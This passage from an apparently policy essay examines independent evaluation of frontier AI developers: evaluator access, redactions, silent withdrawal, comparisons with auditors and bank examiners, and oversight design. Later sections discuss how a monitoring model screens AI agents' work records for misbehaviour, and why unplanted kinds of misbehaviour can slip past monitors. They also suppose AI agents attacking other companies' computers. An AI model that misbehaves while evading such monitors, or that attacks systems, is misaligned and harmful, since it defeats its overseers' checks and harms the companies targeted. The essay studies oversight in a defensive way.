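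In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would deter an employee with a complaint about a manager, the person an investigator most wants to hear from. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

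Developers have good reasons to limit access. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but every outsider given access is another possible route to a company's secrets. A law could require developers to give evaluators the same access as their own safety staff, under the same security rules. An independent arbiter could then settle disputes within days. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but both belong to the organisation it is assessing.

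### What the public gets to read

In 2025, OpenAI's contracts required assessors to get its written approval before publishing. The newer agreements are much better. Apollo Research will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but can't demand a cut just because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work essential.

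Two restrictions could still keep a lot from the public. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce can't publish any results on internal-only models, which may be the ones outsiders know least about, but its full findings go to the foundation's safety committee.

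Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's reports. It can require cuts only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model design, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a cut is justified.

But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared under broader terms, which let Anthropic remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. The work began in August, two months before Anthropic announced the narrower categories, so an older agreement may explain the difference.

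The public therefore got METR's conclusions but had to take much of the reasoning on trust. Anthropic's explanation may well be true, since details of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to a rival. But a company that wanted to hide embarrassing evidence could give the same explanation. Someone without a stake in the company could read the full report and decide whether each cut was justified. A sealed copy held outside the company would also let a court or a later investigator check whether the company had been honest about its reasons for the cuts.

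### Leaving quietly

An evaluator who is free to publish still has little power if the developer can end the evaluation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which any participant could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company saw its results and left.

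The report acknowledges that METR's need for good working relationships with companies affected which redactions it contested. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Each choice sounds reasonable, but together they show how an honest evaluator can become gentler with companies even when nobody offers it anything in return.

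In the United States, a listed company can't dismiss its auditor silently. It must tell investors within four business days and disclose certain disagreements with the auditor, who then states in writing whether it agrees with the company's account. An AI developer could promise to follow the same rules when it dismisses an evaluator, and let the evaluator publish whatever it had found by then.

| | Who selects | Who pays | Who can redact | Who can end it |
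|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies tokens | Anthropic, though METR can object publicly | Anthropic |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI | It ends after six weeks, and a longer one needs OpenAI's agreement |
| Auditor of a listed US company | A committee of the company's board | The company | The auditor writes its own opinion | The company, which must disclose it |
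| Resident bank examiner | The regulator | The regulator, sometimes from fees on banks | The regulator, which keeps most findings confidential | The regulator or the legislature |

Anthropic compares METR's team to resident bank examiners, but unlike a bank, Anthropic can tell its examiners to leave. Gyges also objects that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has.

Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This goes further than any voluntary promise, because a developer covered by the law can't decide to stop being audited. But if it can choose and pay the auditor, it can still look for a lenient one, as companies do in accounting.

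New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mostly relies on developers to report on themselves. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. A fine that small won't persuade a company to report an incident it expects to keep secret, so the law needs someone inside the company who might notice the failure to report.

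The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let evaluators work without a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Dropping licences would increase the number of evaluators, which helps if someone other than the developer selects the evaluator. If the developer selects, it mainly gives them more lenient evaluators to choose from. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic has said it will rewrite that part, and the new wording could determine whether audits like those in Illinois survive.

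### Checking the evaluators

Legal authority didn't stop bank examiners from deferring to the banks they supervised. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervision had failed. His 2009 report described a culture of deference to banks, and one person he interviewed reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. In 2012 the New York Fed fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, who said that her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

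Banks could also change their regulator by changing their legal form. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Congress later abolished that office. AI companies could similarly choose their regulator if several states or countries competed to host them by offering easier audits.

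The best evidence on how to check examiners comes from banks that state and federal examiners take turns inspecting, on a schedule set by law. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, found that federal examiners lowered the same banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. It found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs in banking, and attributed the gap mainly to state examiners' concern for the local economy and partly to differences in resources. A state that depends on taxes from AI companies might be lenient for the same reason, even if its auditors are honest.

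The leniency became visible because two examiners took turns rating the same bank. AI evaluators could be compared in the same way if a second team, drawn by lot, repeated a small part of each evaluation without seeing the first team's answers. If each evaluation costs $2 million and the second team repeats a tenth of it, the check adds roughly $200,000.

The second team's choice of what to repeat has to stay secret until the first team has finished. KPMG learned in advance which of its audits the US accounting oversight board would inspect, because former board staff passed on the information. The firm used it to improve the files before the inspectors arrived, and paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. If the board had chosen the audits by lot on the morning of the inspection, nobody could have leaked the choice beforehand.

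### What to give to people and what to software

Much of the checking is more than any team of people could do. Suppose a company's AI agents produce a million records of their work each month, and 100 of those records show serious misbehaviour. A model screens them all and flags 2,000, including 80 of the 100. A few people can then read the flagged records and decide which are serious.

They also need to know how many the model missed. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged records has only about a 2 percent chance of including even one of the missing 20. Planting 100 known examples and counting how many the model flags works better. If it catches 80, its true success rate on such examples is probably between about 70 and 90 percent. Misbehaviour that nobody thought to plant could still get through, even if a second model also checks the records, because leading models share many errors.

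| Who or what decides | Suitable tasks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A rule | Enforcing deadlines, checking that the model in use is the one evaluators tested | Anyone can verify the answer |
| A lot | Choosing evaluators, second signatories and files to recheck | Nobody knows in advance whom to influence |
| A model | Reading millions of records, running planted cases | People are too slow, and auditors can measure the model's errors |
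| A person | Interviewing staff, judging whether a risk is acceptable, responding to surprises | Much of the information isn't on record, and someone has to answer for the decision |

Some decisions will need several of these arrangements. For example, a rule might hold back a model because it scored above a limit on a test of hacking skill, and an official might then find that the test was faulty. She needs the power to override the rule, or a bad test could block a harmless product for months. But a developer would pay a larger bribe for that override than for almost anything else she does.

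Requiring overseers to put their reasons in writing lets an auditor check them later. If an overseer says a test was faulty, another team can rerun it. If she gives the same excuse every time a particular company makes a request, the pattern will show up in the files.

Requiring a second signature makes the override harder to buy. Suppose 5 percent of qualified officials are captured. If the second signatory is chosen by lot, the chance that both are captured is about a quarter of 1 percent. If the first official can choose her own partner, it could be close to 5 percent, because a captured official could pick another. The second official should also write down her view before she sees the first one's reasons, or she may simply agree. None of this helps if the software lets someone switch off the limit without either signature, so the safeguards on system operators apply here too.

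### Delay and divided blame

Spreading power has serious drawbacks. Suppose a launch needs approval from six bodies, each of which takes two weeks and wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound proposals. If they work in turn, they take three months to decide and block about 26 percent of sound proposals. When a bad launch gets through, each body can blame the other five. In Punjab, a single extra approval raised the price of office supplies.

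Most of this harm comes from giving everyone a veto over the same decision, which these arrangements don't require. One office can run the draw, another can pay the flat fees, and the evaluators can investigate and publish. None of them needs to approve the launch. A single named official can make that decision by a fixed date, using the evaluators' reports, so it is clear who is responsible.

The law must still specify what happens if she misses the date. Automatic approval would reward developers for overwhelming her with paperwork, while automatic delay would let her demand payment for a faster decision, as officials in Bihar did. Approval is the safer default for a routine update, and delay is safer for a model that has crossed a warning threshold. Developers will then try to get their models classed as routine, so an evaluator should make that classification.

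Emergencies need a different rule. If AI agents are attacking another company's computers, waiting for two signatures could be disastrous, so any one of several people should be able to stop them. Restarting them should still require two people. If two people can each order a stop, and each does so on 5 percent of the occasions when nothing is wrong, the system will stop unnecessarily on about 10 percent of those occasions. To limit the disruption, each stop could expire after a day unless a second person confirms it.

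Urgent repairs are harder to accommodate. A change that closes a security hole can't wait for a panel, and a dishonest developer could describe almost any change as urgent. Developers could be allowed to make urgent changes immediately if they sent the evaluators the old and new versions the same day, so that the evaluators could reverse any change that wasn't a real repair. For that day, the public would be relying on the developer alone.

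Naming one official also gives developers an obvious person to capture. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on real decisions. A captured official could ignore those findings. That would be harder if the reports were published before her decision and she had to respond to them in writing.
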